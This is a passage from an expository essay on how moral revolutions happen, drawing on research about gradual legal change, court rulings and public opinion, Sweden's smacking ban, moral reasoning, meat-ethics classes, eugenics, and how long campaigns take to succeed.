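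If the limit drops to 10 percent at once, a new firm that obeys is 40 points away from its partner and loses £1,600. A new firm that copies its partner has a 5 percent chance of losing £1,600 plus the fine, so its expected loss is £180. Its partner won't report it, because bringing the new firm down to 10 percent would cost the partner £1,600 as well. Every new firm therefore breaks the law. The following year's new firms pair with firms that are already breaking it, so they break it too.

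Now suppose the government first lowers the limit to 40 percent. Obeying costs a new firm £100, while copying its partner costs an expected £105 (5 percent of £2,100), so obeying is slightly cheaper. Once these firms are the established ones, the government lowers the limit to 30 percent and the next firms face the same choice. After four steps, every firm takes 10 percent in cash. If a new firm took 50 percent, its partner would now gain £1,600 by reporting it. Firms have begun to help the government enforce the law because it now matches what they do.

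In the full model, people also have their own preferences. After an abrupt change, those who prefer mild conduct eventually obey and report others, but some lawbreaking persists. Acemoglu and Jackson prove the contrast between sudden and gradual change for cases where people care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences and the government catches few offenders by itself. They also find that a slightly higher fine reduces the number of offenders but makes the remaining ones behave worse, because they expect to get away with breaking the law only when they meet one another. Their shorter article, also called *Social norms and the enforcement of laws*, gives smoking as an example of gradual success. Governments banned it first in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later in offices.

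The model fits dueling and footbinding well, because the people nearest the offense usually took part in it or approved of it. It fits less well where a practice has victims who can complain. Acemoglu and Jackson cite federal civil rights laws, which changed conduct and norms in the American South, where racial discrimination had been routine in the late 1950s. They credit this partly to the resources behind the laws, and in their model a large enough increase in fines or policing does produce full obedience. But Black Southerners also had strong reasons to report discrimination, whatever their white neighbors thought of the law.

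Gradual change can also prolong the victims' suffering. After Parliament ended the slave trade, people in the colonies remained enslaved for another quarter of a century.

### What a court ruling tells people

Rulings on same-sex marriage gave researchers a rare chance to measure the expressive effect of law, because a ruling comes on a single day and researchers can survey the same people before and after it. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 Americans five times between March and July 2015. In June, the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. After the ruling, respondents perceived more public support for same-sex marriage than before, but their own opinions had not changed.

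In a separate experiment, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that a favorable ruling was likely. These participants raised their estimates of public support and also became more supportive themselves. The results may differ from the surveys' because a ruling changes personal opinions only briefly, or only in people who have just read about it. The surveys followed real events for longer but had no comparable country without a ruling, so other news that summer could have contributed to their results.

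Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by members of the same research group, reports that perceived support rose by twice as much as personal support had risen in the previous 15 years. Support had already risen too far in Gallup's polls for this to be true in percentage points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The article suggests that people may have trusted the Court to know which way opinion was moving, or may have noticed the celebrations, such as the rainbow lights on the White House.

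The Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion helped distinguish between these explanations. If people inferred public opinion from the Court's rulings, they should have lowered their estimates of support for legal abortion. But Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that these estimates rose by 2 to 2.4 percentage points after the ruling. People probably learned more from news of protests and of polls favoring legal abortion than from the decision. Their own moral views didn't change measurably. The ruling also damaged the Court's standing with people who disliked the decision, since the share of Democrats who considered the Court legitimate fell by about 11 points.

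So a law does not signal public approval just because an official body adopts it. The same-sex marriage ruling seems to have worked as a signal partly because many people celebrated it in public, and an unpopular ruling can publicize the opposition instead. Even when a ruling does signal approval, it is less reliable than the true figures that researchers gave Saudi husbands, because people have to guess others' views from the ruling and the reaction to it.

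A larger study found that personal attitudes may change too. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues analyzed 12 years of website visitors' responses, about a million in all, to tests of bias against gay people. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.* (2019), bias declined about twice as fast after a state legalized same-sex marriage as it had before. In the 15 states that had not legalized it before the Supreme Court's ruling, bias increased just afterward.

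Legalization happened at different times in different states, so a single national event cannot easily explain the faster decline. But states may have changed their laws when local opinion was already moving fastest. Hehman said a "groundswell" probably led to the laws, according to Voice of America, and he thinks that laws and attitudes may reinforce each other. Also, the people who visit a website to test their own bias are not a representative sample of any state.

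Hehman suggests that the backlash came from states where support had not reached a tipping point. Or people may have resented a decision imposed from outside. Federal judges had also imposed same-sex marriage on some of the 35 states that legalized it earlier, including Utah and Oklahoma. If people were reacting to outside decisions, bias should have increased in those court-ordered states too, but not in states where legislators or voters made the decision.

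### Sweden's ban on hitting children

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to prohibit parents from hitting their children. The ban was mostly a signal. It carried no penalty of its own, although a parent who injured a child could still be prosecuted for assault. The Ministry of Justice sent every household with children a brochure on how to raise them without smacking, according to Better Care Network's *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023).

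Better Care Network, which favors bans on corporal punishment, says that parents regularly smacked half of Swedish children in the 1970s and only a few percent in the 2000s. The decline is large, but it began in a society that was already changing. Sweden had banned corporal punishment in schools and institutions in 1958, according to Future Policy's *Sweden's Children and Parent Code*. Joan Durrant's *The Swedish Ban on Corporal Punishment* (1996) describes the 1979 law as the logical end of a decades-long process.

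The clearest evidence that opinion came first is *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment* (2000), a statistical analysis of attitudes over time. It found that support for hitting children began to fall years before the ban and fell no faster afterward. It concluded that changing opinion may have produced the law, but the law had not changed opinion. However, a decline usually slows as fewer supporters remain, so the law could still have had some effect by keeping support falling at the same rate.

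The law may have changed behavior more than opinion. If Better Care Network's figure is right, about half of parents were still smacking their children regularly in the 1970s, when support for it had been falling for years. Some of them probably disapproved of smacking, or did it because their own parents expected it. A ban would have given these parents an answer to grandparents who thought they were spoiling the child. This is plausible, but no comparison shows how quickly Swedish parents would have stopped without the law, and the brochure arrived too close to the ban for anyone to separate their effects.

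Evidence from other countries does not settle the question either. Finland banned corporal punishment in 1983, Norway in 1987 and Austria in 1989, and 18 European countries had done so by the time of Bussmann, Erthal and Schroth's *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (2009). Nordstjernan's *Swedish law against spanking* describes a research review which found that bans go together with less smacking and less support for it, but that the decline seems to start before the law. The countries that pass bans are probably those where parents are already giving up the practice.

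Opponents of the ban argue that it made serious violence worse. The Christian Institute's *Sweden's smacking ban* cites a 489 percent increase between 1981 and 1994 in cases of physical child abuse classified as criminal assaults. But the policy's stated goals included identifying children at risk earlier, according to Durrant's *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban* (1999). If teachers and neighbors became less tolerant of violence, they would have reported more of it even as it declined, much as partners in Acemoglu and Jackson's model start reporting once the norm agrees with the law. Police figures alone can't show whether children were suffering more assaults or adults were reporting more of them. Repeated surveys that asked young people what had happened to them would be a better test.

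### Do people need security before they can widen their sympathies?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think institutions matter at an earlier stage, because they shape the moral psychology people grow up with. Their 2016 paper, *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, tries to explain one kind of moral progress, in which people extend moral concern to those outside their own group. Some evolutionary thinkers doubt that this can go very far, because natural selection favored humans who were loyal to their group and wary of strangers. Buchanan and Powell reply that evolution gave people a flexible response to outsiders rather than a fixed hostility. On their theory, children who grow up amid signs of threat from outsiders develop narrower sympathies than children who grow up in safety, much as some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect chemicals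 from a predator.

In their later book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favorable conditions. Governments that protect people from violence and disease, and give them fair ways to settle disputes, therefore make moral progress possible even if no law mentions the group that benefits. The theory also implies that people's sympathies may narrow again if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. A politician could cause this by convincing people that outsiders threaten them, even if they are as safe as before.

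Hanno Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that moral progress need not depend on wider sympathy. People can learn to feel disgust at certain conduct, and he thinks disgust is easier to redirect than sympathy. Someone who finds cruelty revolting may refuse to take part in it without feeling close to the victims. If he is right, reformers may not have to wait until everyone feels secure.

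British abolition gives some support to both sides. Fear of the French Revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. But Parliament ended the slave trade during the war with Napoleon, and the abolitionists had grown up with far more disease and early death than people in rich countries face today. Many of them were moved by fear of divine punishment, which could even grow stronger when the country was in danger. Security may therefore matter more for maintaining inclusive attitudes than for starting them. The theory applies less to dueling and footbinding, since ending them didn't require people to accept outsiders. China also gave up footbinding during decades of invasion, revolution and civil war.

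## What did moral argument contribute?

An old argument can be necessary to a moral revolution without explaining when the change happened. Writers on moral revolutions tend to give argument a small role because the arguments were old, but that reason is weaker than it looks.

Suppose a fifth of the people in a town think the slave trade is wrong in both the 1770s and the 1780s. In the 1770s nobody asks them to act, and nobody petitions Parliament. In the 1780s a committee goes door to door with a petition, and a fifth of the town signs. The committee explains the whole difference between the two decades, but it would have collected no signatures if no argument had ever persuaded anyone.

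The same inference would also rule out honor as a cause, since gentlemen had cared about honor for as long as clergymen had condemned duels. Appiah can answer that the honor world changed even though the wish for respect did not. A defender of argument can reply similarly that the reasoning against the slave trade was old in the 1780s, but the mass audience and some of the facts were new. Defenders of the trade said it trained seamen for the navy, but Clarkson used the crew lists of slave ships to show that their sailors died at a higher rate than sailors in other trades. An argument can also have an effect that nobody notices at the time. In the worked example on footbinding, persuasion freed no girls by itself but allowed a smaller pledge to succeed.

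To show that argument did nothing, we would need to find places that gave up a practice even though hardly anyone there had heard the case against it. Footbinding in rural China comes closest, since women there seldom remembered hearing the reformers' arguments. That is a much better reason to doubt that argument mattered there than the fact that the arguments existed long before the practice ended. Nobody has made a similar comparison for dueling.

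### How reasoning might extend concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known account of how reasoning could widen moral concern. A man who wants his neighbors to accept his conduct has to offer reasons they could accept too, so he can't treat his own interests as more important than theirs just because they are his. But then he has no obvious ground for ignoring the interests of the next village, or of foreigners, or, in Singer's view, of animals. People who begin by justifying themselves to a few others may therefore end up considering the interests of many more than they intended.

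Steven Pinker argues that past moral improvements owed much to "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking" (quoted in Rehren and Blunden, 2024, *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*). Part of his evidence is that scores on intelligence tests rose steadily through the 20th century. Rehren and Blunden reply that people who do better on such tests don't obviously reason more often about morality, or change their minds more when they do.

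Over the centuries, values around the world have shifted in a broadly liberal direction. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually discovered moral truths through intuition. Hopster (2019) thinks the trend is easier to explain without moral truths, citing socialization, converging technologies and economies, and lessons learned from history. Societies also influenced one another, as when Britain pressed other countries to give up their slave trades, so their agreement is weaker evidence for moral truths than separate discoveries would be. But Hopster's explanations also include reasoning about consistency, so argument could have driven the trend even if Huemer is wrong about moral truth.

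Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have worked out that idea in the most detail. In what they call consistency reasoning, a person revises one moral judgment because it clashes with another. For example, a landlord might be furious when a bank turns him down because of his accent, yet turn away tenants because of theirs. If a friend points out the resemblance, the landlord can look for a difference that matters, accept the inconsistency, or give up whichever judgment he holds less firmly.

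He could decide that the bank was right. But Kumar and Campbell argue that such reasoning tends toward inclusion when people have accurate beliefs about what a despised group is like and how others treat it. On this account, the autobiographies of Olaudah Equiano and Mary Prince mattered because they supplied facts that made the comparison hard to avoid. Kumar and Campbell also expect change based on good reasons to last longer than change that follows fashion or famous people.

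Rehren and Blunden examined the evidence for this theory and found only three papers, all on how people judge trolley dilemmas. In one, participants rated two ways of saving five people from a trolley by killing one person, either diverting it with a switch or pushing someone in front of it. Those who considered the push first were more likely to rate the two acts alike. Kumar and Campbell think that these participants noticed a similarity and adjusted their second answer to fit. Other researchers explain the effect differently, and judgments about trolleys may reveal little about how people come to reject slavery. Even if Kumar and Campbell are right, the order of the questions helped determine which judgment participants changed, which gives little reason to trust the method. Order also affects the judgments of professional philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's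 *Moral Reasoning*.

Rehren and Blunden conclude that "we have no idea" whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They mean direct causation, in which many people reason their way to a new belief. They set aside the possibility that a few people reason and everyone else follows because of prestige, law or conformity. The British campaign, which began with a committee of 12, fits that possibility better.

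### Does reasoning only follow intuition?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning drives moral judgment even in individuals. In his view, people usually feel at once that an act is wrong and then look for reasons, much as a lawyer looks for points in a client's favor. His best-known evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which participants who read about something taboo but apparently harmless, such as siblings kissing, kept condemning it even after they failed to explain why it was wrong.

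Kumar and May offer several replies in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. Someone may sense that incest is risky without being able to put the reasoning into words. Or a participant may think "incest is wrong" is reason enough, and be at a loss only when the researcher asks for a further reason. People can also easily explain why assault or cheating is wrong, and slavery is more like those than like a harmless taboo. Other experiments seemed to show that a bad smell or a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher, but a later review of published and unpublished studies found that the effect was tiny at best.

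These replies weaken Haidt's evidence more than his conclusion, since they show that reasoning could be at work, not that it usually is. Haidt also gives argument a role in conversation. He believes people seldom overturn their own intuitions by thinking alone, but a friend can make them see a case differently. Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She says that their kindness made her willing to listen, but that she might never have changed without their arguments. Her memory is weak evidence of what changed her mind, but Haidt and his critics could both accept her account.

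The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michele Moody-Adams also treat moral argument as part of social life. Kitcher sees morality as a way of solving the problems people create when they live together and ignore one another's needs. He therefore thinks progress depends on conversations in which those who suffer under a rule can complain and the others have to answer. If only comfortable people take part, they may leave out the most important fact. Anderson's concern about bias among the powerful is similar.

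Moody-Adams argues that moral reformers usually start from an idea people already accept, such as justice, rather than inventing a new one. In her view, they show that the idea applies where nobody has been applying it, and try to build that understanding into laws and customs. If she is right, it isn't surprising that the case against slavery was made long before abolition. Baxter and Clarkson could share a principle that the country still had to put into practice in 1787.

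### One class on eating meat

Researchers rarely measure how an argument affects conduct outside a laboratory. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer did so in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In about half the discussion groups, students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film showing factory farms. The other groups read and discussed an article on giving to charity.

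The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat, and did not change among the others. The reduction lasted at least several weeks. Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, because his earlier studies had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

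The three researchers repeated the experiment for *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time all the students read and discussed the article, but only half the groups saw the film. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking the courses.

| Experiment and group | Purchases of $4.99 or more | With meat, before | With meat, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, charity class | 2,775 | 52% | 52% |
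| 2020, meat class | 3,206 | 52% | 45% |
| 2023, no class | 2,399 | 52% | 53% |
| 2023, meat class without film | 672 | 50% | 47% |
| 2023, meat class with film | 671 | 51% | 37% |

The three-point fall without the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat fell from 30 to 25 percent in the groups without the film, a drop that was barely statistically significant. They had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, far fewer than planned. So there is fairly good evidence that teaching can reduce meat purchases, but only weak evidence that reading and discussion can do it without a film.

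It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the argument. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most, the film's emotional impact next and rational argument least. His co-authors give reason a larger role. In 2020 every instructor of the meat class was vegetarian, but in the later experiment students with nonvegetarian instructors cut back about as much. The instructor's example was therefore probably not essential. Classmates may have mattered more. At the end of the later class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who did ranged from 5 to 79 percent across groups, and one instructor saw a student stand up and announce they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

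Other attempts have had mixed results. In an experiment at Occidental College that Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarize, economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of their purchases, then gradually rose again by the end of the year. A later analysis covering three years of meals found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points and no sign of a reversal, so it isn't settled how long such effects last. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat and animal products* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments with a 20-minute film. Viewers intended to eat much less meat after seeing it, but their consumption did not fall.

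*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2024) combined 41 randomized studies of many kinds of persuasion and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. An effect of that size would change a yes-or-no choice for about three people in a hundred. The estimate is disputed. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025) reports that two reviewers commissioned by The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, were critical overall. One of them, Jan, objected to how the analysis handled missing data and to its using only one outcome from each study.

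Even the best of these results fall far short of a moral revolution. The Riverside researchers found that many students bought somewhat less meat, but almost none became vegetarian. The charity lesson may even have backfired, since students who read that it was wrong to spend money on luxuries were less likely than the others to plan to avoid them. But a lesson that shifts a minority slightly could still matter to a campaign that needs people who will sign when asked.

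### The same levers in a bad cause

The methods of moral reform can also serve harmful causes. Concern for honor kept gentlemen dueling long before it helped to stop them. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, used many of the same methods as reform movements. Supporters founded a national society in Britain in 1907 and another in the United States in the 1920s. Biologists and doctors endorsed eugenics, and universities taught it. State fairs held "Fitter Families" contests and gave medals to the winners, which made good breeding a matter of honor. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. More than 30 states eventually had one, and American authorities sterilized roughly 60,000 people.

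Eugenicists also had arguments. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a nation that could ask its best citizens to die in war could ask a smaller sacrifice of people like her. He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Holmes was reasoning from consistency, but he used it to justify more compulsion rather than to extend moral concern.

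Holmes's argument depended on false beliefs. The Court accepted that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feebleminded". Later research found that Buck had been an ordinary pupil and that her daughter had made the honor roll before dying at eight. The case supports Kumar and Campbell's warning that consistency reasoning needs accurate facts. It also supports Kitcher's demand that those affected be heard, because Buck's lawyer sympathized with the sterilization program and called no witnesses. A bad practice can continue after the arguments for it have been refuted, as dueling did. Geneticists were attacking the science of eugenics in the 1920s, but some states kept sterilizing people into the 1970s.

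So we can't distinguish reform from mere change by whether people argued for it. A simpler test is to judge the result. According to *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), we can plausibly call a development progress if we have plausible moral standards and good evidence that it meets them. Cheap factory yarn would pass this test wherever it ended footbinding, because girls there could walk without pain whether or not anyone had reasoned about the practice. Someone who also values a better understanding of why footbinding was wrong can count both as progress, since Buchanan and Powell hold that there is more than one basic type of moral progress.

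An abolitionist in 1790 and a eugenicist in 1920 could both point to a growing movement, respectable supporters and a confident belief that history was on their side. Neither could know how later generations would judge their cause. But they could check their facts, ask whether they would accept the same treatment themselves, and listen to the people whose lives were at stake. Abolitionists sold Equiano's account of his own enslavement all over Britain, while Carrie Buck was barely heard at the trial that decided her future.

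## How long do moral revolutions take?

By the usual account, footbinding ended within a generation. But if we count from Che Ruoshui's objection to it in the 13th century, ending it took well over 600 years. Both counts are accurate, but they suggest very different waits for a reformer.

Most claims about the speed of a moral revolution are based on one of three periods. The first runs from the earliest known argument against a practice to the first organized campaign against it. The second runs from the start of that campaign to a law against the practice. The third runs from the start of the campaign to the point when the practice has nearly disappeared.

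How long it took to end dueling in England depends heavily on the starting date. James I banned duels in February 1614 with *By the King. A proclamation against priuate challenges and combats*. In *The Charge of Sir Francis Bacon Knight*, his attorney general asked the Star Chamber, a royal court, to help "tame and reclaim that evil". Neither did much good, since Charles II later complained in *A Proclamation Against Fighting of Duels* that duels had become "too frequent, especially with Persons of quality". According to Lloyd-Jones (2025), in *A ‘new Canterbury Tale’*, opponents formed an Association for the Discouragement of Duelling in 1842, and the last duel between two Englishmen on English soil probably took place in 1852. By these dates, the argument took 228 years, from the ban to the association, and the change in behavior took another 10.

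But Peltonen (2001), in *Francis Bacon, the Earl of Northampton, and the Jacobean Anti-Duelling Campaign*, treats the efforts of 1614 as a campaign. If the campaign started then, the argument clock reads almost zero and the behavior clock reads 238 years. The table dates the campaign from 1842, when gentlemen could join an anti-duelling society.

| Change | Argument clock | Law clock | Behavior clock | Main levers tried | Force used? |
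|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling, Britain | 228 years (1614–1842) | Law came first; new army rules after 2 years | 10 years (to 1852) | Honor, societies, army rules | Yes, but courts were lenient |
| Footbinding, Tinghsien | About 600 years (to 1874) | 38 years (to 1912) | About 50 years (to the mid-1920s) | Pledges, national honor, law | Fines in parts of China |
| Footbinding, Taiwan | Over 600 years (to 1895) | 20 years (to 1915) | About 25 years; 11% of women still bound in 1920 | Official campaign, law | Yes, from 1915 |
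| British colonial slavery | About 100 years (to 1787) | 46 years (to 1833) | 51 years (to 1838) | Movement, honor, law | Yes |
| Female genital cutting, Kenya | About 20 years (to 1929) | 72 years (to 2001) | Unfinished; 15% of women in 2022 | Churches, schools, law | Yes |
| Female genital cutting, The Gambia | Unknown | About 30 years (1980s–2015) | Unfinished; 73% of women in 2019–20 | Women's groups, village classes, law | Yes, but rarely |
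| Same-sex marriage, United States | About 40 years (1953–1991) | 24 years (to 2015) | Opinion unfinished; 65% in favor in 2026 | Contact, movement, courts | Court orders to officials |

Economic change also helped to end footbinding in both places, but no campaigner controlled it. For same-sex marriage, the period of argument runs from when *ONE*, an American magazine for gay readers, raised the idea on its cover to when three couples sued Hawaii for the right to marry. The practice that ended in 2015 was the states' refusal to marry same-sex couples, so the law and the behavior changed together. The last figure in the same-sex marriage row therefore measures opinion.

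Kenya took the longest of the cases in the table to pass a law. Protestant missionaries had objected to female genital cutting since the early 20th century, and in 1929 some required church members to renounce it with a signature or thumbprint. Many members left and founded independent churches and schools. Mackie lists Kenya among the places where colonial attempts at a ban provoked a political reaction. After independence, Kenya outlawed the cutting of girls in 2001 and of adult women in 2011. In its national surveys, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who had undergone cutting fell from 38 percent in 1998 to 15 percent in 2022.

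### Which comparisons are fair?

The argument clock is the least reliable of the three because it depends on whose objections survive in writing. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slaveholding itself in a sermon around 380. Starting with him instead of the Quakers would lengthen the argument clock for slavery from about 100 years to about 1,400. Most mothers who hated footbinding or female genital cutting left no record of their objections.

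The campaign's starting date can also mislead. The missionary who founded the first anti-footbinding society in 1874 worked in Xiamen, nearly a thousand miles south of Tinghsien, and probably no one in Tinghsien heard of him for years. If we count from the national societies of the 1890s instead, the time it took for behavior to change drops from about 50 years to 30.

Dating a moral revolution by how common a practice is misses changes in how harmful the practice is. In one Sudanese village that Mackie describes, families switched around 1969 from infibulation to a less severe kind of cutting. A survey that recorded only whether girls had been cut would have shown no progress. Similarly, Shoemaker found that London duels became much less deadly long before they became rare.

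We can still reasonably ask whether the law in a single place came before or after the change in behavior, or compare the same practice in two places over the same years, as Cheng and colleagues did with Taiwanese townships. But we can't tell which lever is fastest by subtracting one row of the table from another, because the campaigns used several levers at once and faced very different opponents. We also can't tell from the table whether change takes longer without force, since every row includes some legal compulsion.

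### Why nothing seems to happen for so long

People living through the last years of a custom often expected it to fade slowly. In the 1890s, reform-minded Chinese women agreed that footbinding was useless but thought people could give it up only gradually. An educated Sudanese person guessed that infibulation might take up to 300 years to end. Mackie, who reports both opinions, argues that we should not expect a convention to fade at all. All of Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five o'clock one Sunday morning in September 1967. Even if most Swedes had wanted the change for years, a driver who switched sides alone would have risked an accident.

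Suppose 100 families marry among themselves and all follow a custom that affects their girls, which families can safely drop only if at least 40 do so together. At first nobody objects to it, and then one more family turns against it each year. An opinion poll would show opposition rising by one percentage point a year, but the number of girls affected wouldn't fall for 39 years. In the 40th year, the objectors can pledge to drop the custom together. If 40 families are also enough to make the others follow, the custom collapses almost at once, and outsiders may conclude that it ended in a year.

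Mackie therefore advises reformers and their funders to measure progress by attitudes rather than behavior. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 percent of both the women and the men wanted to abolish cutting, yet 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. He calls this a sure sign that people are stuck in a convention they would like to leave.

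But Somalia did not abandon cutting. In a national survey published in 2020, 99 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it. This doesn't refute the theory, because university students were an unusual group in 1980 and civil war later destroyed much of the state. But it shows a risk in the advice, since a funder who watched only attitudes could support a failing campaign for decades. A better early measure might be how many families say they would stop if a given number of their neighbors did, and how many know their neighbors would say the same.

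Behavior can also change before attitudes do. In 1829 a duel strengthened Wellington. In 1852 Frederick Romilly, a member of Parliament for Canterbury, fought George Smythe, who held the city's other seat. *The Times* mocked them for taking fright at a pheasant, and local Dissenters pledged to support neither. Romilly lost his seat, and his committee blamed the duel. (Smythe withdrew too, but Lloyd-Jones thinks that was part of a political bargain.) Yet some officers still held to the code ten years after the last English duel. In 1862 a court-martial heard that a colonel had tried to bully a captain out of his regiment for not having fought a duel.

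### How fast can opinion move?

Opinions depend less on coordination than marriages do, so they can change gradually. Part of this change comes from younger generations replacing older ones (cohort replacement), which doesn't require persuading adults.

Suppose that 2 percent of adults die each year and are replaced by new adults, and that 80 percent of the new adults support a reform that only 20 percent of those who died supported. That 60-point difference raises support by 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 points a year, so a 30-point rise would take 25 years. The pace would probably slow later, as more of the people dying were supporters. Even if every new adult supported the reform and everyone who died had opposed it, replacement could add only 2 points a year, so any faster rise would require people to change their minds.

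Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than 1.2 points a year. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) used the General Social Survey to track support from 12 percent in 1988 to 59 percent in 2016, and estimated an average rise of 1.76 points a year. Generational replacement could account for all of that rise only if support were 88 points higher among new adults than among the people they replaced.

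The change was sometimes much faster. The share of Americans in the survey who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "always wrong" fell from 77 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 1993. In the example, two years of replacement could lower that figure by 4 points at most. Sampling error could explain a few more points, but the rest of the 11-point drop has to come from people changing their answers.

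*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) used the same survey to separate the effect of younger generations replacing older ones from the effect of people changing their minds. It measured the share of people who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all". It estimated replacement from differences between birth years, and changes of mind from differences between survey years among people born in the same year.

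| Period | Points from replacement | Points from people changing their minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

Replacement never added much more than half a point a year, well below the 1.2 in the example. From 1973 to 1991 opinion hardly seemed to move, because more tolerant people were replacing less tolerant ones while everyone else was becoming slightly more hostile. A campaigner who looked only at the total would have missed the gains from replacement. This split is approximate, because the method fits straight lines and can't fully separate the effects of aging from those of generation.

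Survey evidence also suggests that support for same-sex marriage grew both because people changed their minds and because a new generation came of age. In Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds*, 14 percent of Americans said they had changed their minds in favor of it, although Pew credited much of the overall shift to the arrival of the Millennial generation.

### Campaigns that stalled, failed or reversed

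The best-known moral revolutions are the ones that succeeded, so their average duration is a poor guide to how long a new campaign would take. Using it would be like estimating how long it takes to become a professional musician by asking only professional musicians.

Many opinions in Rosenfeld's data hardly changed. He examined 483 attitudes that the survey had measured at least three times over ten years or more, and the median change was 0.24 percentage points a year. At that pace, the rise in support for same-sex marriage would have taken about 200 years instead of 28. In 1972, 49 percent of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion. In 2016, after decades of campaigning on both sides, 44 percent did. Many of the 483 attitudes had no campaign behind them, so the median doesn't measure how often campaigns fail, but same-sex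 marriage is a poor guide to how fast opinions usually change.

The American Temperance Society began its national campaign in 1826, and temperance workers later developed the pledge that missionaries borrowed for their campaign against footbinding. The historian W. J. Rorabaugh estimated that drinking per adult fell by more than half between 1830 and 1840, before any state had banned alcohol outright, though hard times after 1837 probably contributed. Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, took effect in 1920, 94 years after the campaign began. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its previous level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. The country repealed the ban in 1933.

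The pledge was better suited to ending footbinding than drinking. A family that hated binding mainly needed to know that others would stop too. But many drinkers enjoyed alcohol and would have wanted it whatever their neighbors did, so a law against it could not free them from an unwanted custom.

The campaign for animals has had mixed results over two centuries. Parliament protected cattle from cruelty in 1822, reformers founded the society that became the RSPCA in 1824, and Parliament banned bullbaiting and cockfighting in 1835. But world meat production rose from about 70 million metric tons in 1961 to more than 350 million in the early 2020s, according to United Nations figures. Population growth explains part of the increase, but production per person also roughly doubled. Judged by the number of animals killed, the campaign could be called one of the largest failures on record, despite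 its success against blood sports.

Forced labor outlasted its formal abolition. The amendment that ended American slavery in 1865 still allowed it as punishment for crime. Southern states convicted Black men of offenses such as vagrancy and leased them to mines and plantations, a practice Alabama continued until 1928. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people worldwide were doing forced labor on any given day in 2021. For British slavery, we count the behavior as having changed by 1838 because colonial slavery had ended as a legal institution, but if we counted all forced labor, the change would still be incomplete.

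It is also hard to tell when a campaign has failed. In 2008 only 39 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, and its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Rosenfeld recalls that several scholars thought pressing for it would do more harm than good. A list of failed moral campaigns written that year could reasonably have included it. Three years later, most Americans supported same-sex marriage, according to Gallup's *Same-Sex Marriage Support Inches Up to New High of 71%*.

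A list of completed moral revolutions written in 2022 might have included the acceptance of same-sex marriage in the United States. But Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that support has kept falling since then, to 65 percent overall and 37 percent among Republicans in May 2026. The drop among Republicans is too fast for generational replacement to explain, so many of them must have changed their minds, or people with different views must have joined or left the party. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced measures calling for a ban, though most made little progress. The 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide still stands, and more than 800,000 same-sex couples are married.

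## What has AI been shown to do to people's moral and political views?

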